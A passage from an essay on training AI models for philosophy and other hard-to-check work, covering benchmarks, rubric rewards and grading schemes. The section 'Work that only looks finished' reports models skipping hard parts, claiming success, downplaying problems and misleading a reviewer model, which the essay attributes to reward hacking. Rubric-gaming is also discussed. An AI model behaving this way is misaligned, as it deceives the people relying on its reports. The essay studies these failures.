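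Bentham's Bulldog rates current models above most undergraduates but below PhD students in philosophy. In mathematics, models have settled problems that professionals had failed to solve for decades. If the estimate is right, the gap between the two fields is large and in the direction Dai predicted. But it is one person's impression, and philosophy has few famous problems whose solution everyone would recognise, so an equally impressive result there might go unnoticed. Academic philosophers increasingly use AI, as Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) discusses, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because people can find a tool useful without relying on its judgement.

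### Work that only looks finished

The post from Redwood Research, which has become a standard complaint about hard-to-check work, is based on its author's heavy use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The author found that the models seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks. On other large tasks, they often skipped the difficult parts, reported success and played down problems. When asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically answered that they hadn't.

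The author attributes this to reinforcement learning that has rewarded the appearance of success on hard-to-check tasks. A grader who can't tell whether a difficult section is sound may still notice an obvious failure, so a model can score higher by leaving the section out and sounding confident than by making an honest attempt. Using a second model as a reviewer helped, but the first model's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer. The author estimates that prompts and checks designed for the particular fault solved about 80% of one problem and about half of another.

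The post's author also gives about a 70% chance that within a year these faults will be greatly reduced, and about a 45% chance that they will be virtually gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for the models of that time as the author's tasks were for Opus. But the author thinks similar faults will very likely persist where experts often disagree, no program helps, and checking may be about as hard as doing the work.

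This is weak evidence about philosophy. It is one user's experience with two models from one company, on unusually hard tasks that the models often did alone. The detailed examples concern software and experiments, and the author gives none for the remark about conceptual work. The author also says it is often unclear whether a model lacked the ability or didn't apply it. The explanation is plausible and fits what one would expect from a weak grader, but nobody outside the companies can check how they graded these tasks in training.

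There is good evidence that models can improve quickly at work that no program can grade. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About a year later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

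This is strong evidence against the view that training improves only what a program can check, but it is weaker evidence about work on which experts disagree. A freelance project has a client's brief, and a judge can compare the agent's result with the professional's. Two competent people will probably agree much more often about whether a piece of work meets its brief than about whether an argument for shared votes succeeds.

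### Would an earlier version of the model do better?

The August essay proposes that the best model for philosophy may be an intermediate checkpoint, a version saved before the end of training. Its author suspects that heavy reinforcement learning on checkable answers narrows a model's ideas, teaches it to hide its uncertainty, and makes its writing less clear. If so, a version saved before most of that training might reason better about open questions. Developers could train that version further for this purpose and offer it to safety researchers.

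The essay presents this as an untested hypothesis and gives several reasons to doubt it. A model's ability to check its steps and keep a long argument coherent may also come from reinforcement learning. Much of the lost variety may be suppressed and recoverable by prompting. And a checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning may already have learned from reasoning written by other models that had undergone it.

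Another reason is that reinforcement learning changed the variety of Olmo 3's output very little, so a version from just before that stage would hardly have been more varied. The ranking by Cooper and colleagues also counts against the hypothesis, because o3 and GPT-5, both trained to reason at length, were among the best judges of arguments. This is only slight evidence, since judging an argument is different from thinking of one, and these models differ from the others in many ways besides this training.

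A direct test would be fairly cheap. The essay suggests taking model families whose base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions are all public, and having philosophers grade each version's best answer out of many. They would grade the reasoning instead of the verdict, checking whether the model identified a false premise, weighed alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. They would grade the best answer because the earlier version is supposed to have the wider range, and an average would hide a rare good idea among many poor ones.

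### Training on rubrics and expert grades

Developers can try to extend training to hard-to-check work by replacing the marking program with a rubric. An expert lists what a good answer should contain and gives each criterion a weight. A model judge then decides, criterion by criterion, whether an answer meets it. In the simplest version,

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria.

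This divides one vague judgement into many specific ones, on which judges are more likely to agree, but it can reward only what the expert thought of. Suppose a rubric for the voting copies gives two points for comparing them with twins, two for considering fairness to other voters, and one for acknowledging uncertainty. A bland answer that mentions all three scores 5 out of 5, while an answer that starts from the purpose of a vote and brings in fairness but not twins might score 2, even if its argument is better.

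Something like this may have happened with MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning for which philosophers wrote rubrics of 10 to 30 criteria per dilemma. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that models' low scores on it partly reflect how the philosophers wrote the rubrics. They asked models to write their own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, then measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics these covered.

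| | Score for the model's own answer | Share of the philosophers' rubric covered by the model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models can evidently produce many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer, though it can be right to leave some out. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. If a developer had used the original rubrics as a reward, a good part of the reward would have depended on matching one philosopher's way of making a point.

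The right-hand column is poor evidence of moral reasoning, though. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the philosophers' rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either the judge was lenient, or listing the usual considerations in a dilemma is easy even for a weak model. The left-hand column separates strong models from weak ones much better. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that writing a rubric shows what a model knows, and that organising that knowledge into a sound analysis is a different task.

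They also counted considerations that appeared on only one side, and found 2.26 times as many on the models' side. The ratio was highest, at 4.44, for rubrics written by GPT-5.4, which was also a judge in this comparison. Model judges tend to favour text from their own family, so this may have inflated its figure, although a consideration counted only if a separate check based on an embedding model gave the same result. Raising more considerations also doesn't necessarily make an analysis better.

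These experiments used rubrics only to test models, so they don't show what happens when a developer trains a model on rubric scores over a long period. Such training would give a model the most opportunity to learn to mention every criterion without connecting them.

Expert grading is the main alternative. Bentham's Bulldog suggests having philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not the philosophers share their conclusions. The resulting AIs, which should be somewhat better than their graders, would then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each generation can recognise philosophy that is better than its own. Graders must also judge quality separately from agreement, which is difficult because a strange conclusion is itself some evidence that the reasoning went wrong.

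If graders even slightly favour familiar arguments, each round of training could strengthen that preference. The August essay warns that training against a model judge of philosophy would pull a model towards the judge's existing views. A podcast from Forethought, a research organisation, raises a similar worry about moral reasoning, that selecting against conclusions people find weird could lock in something mediocre. Bentham's Bulldog proposes checking whether separately trained AIs converge on the same answers. Convergence would be reassuring if the AIs had learned from different sources, but models trained on mostly the same text and with similar graders could converge on the same mistake.

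Carl Shulman has proposed a way to rely less on philosophical graders. Bentham's Bulldog calls it arguably the most promising plan. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different rules for reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. Developers would then see which rules worked best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and problems in mathematics and physics, and trust the AIs that used those rules to answer questions nobody can check.

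This would reward an unfamiliar way of reasoning if it got results. However, rules that work in physics may not work in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the right answer in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Two AIs could follow the same successful rules but start with different intuitions about whether a copy is a new person, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether it should get a vote. Their records in physics would be equally good, so nobody could use them to decide which AI to believe.
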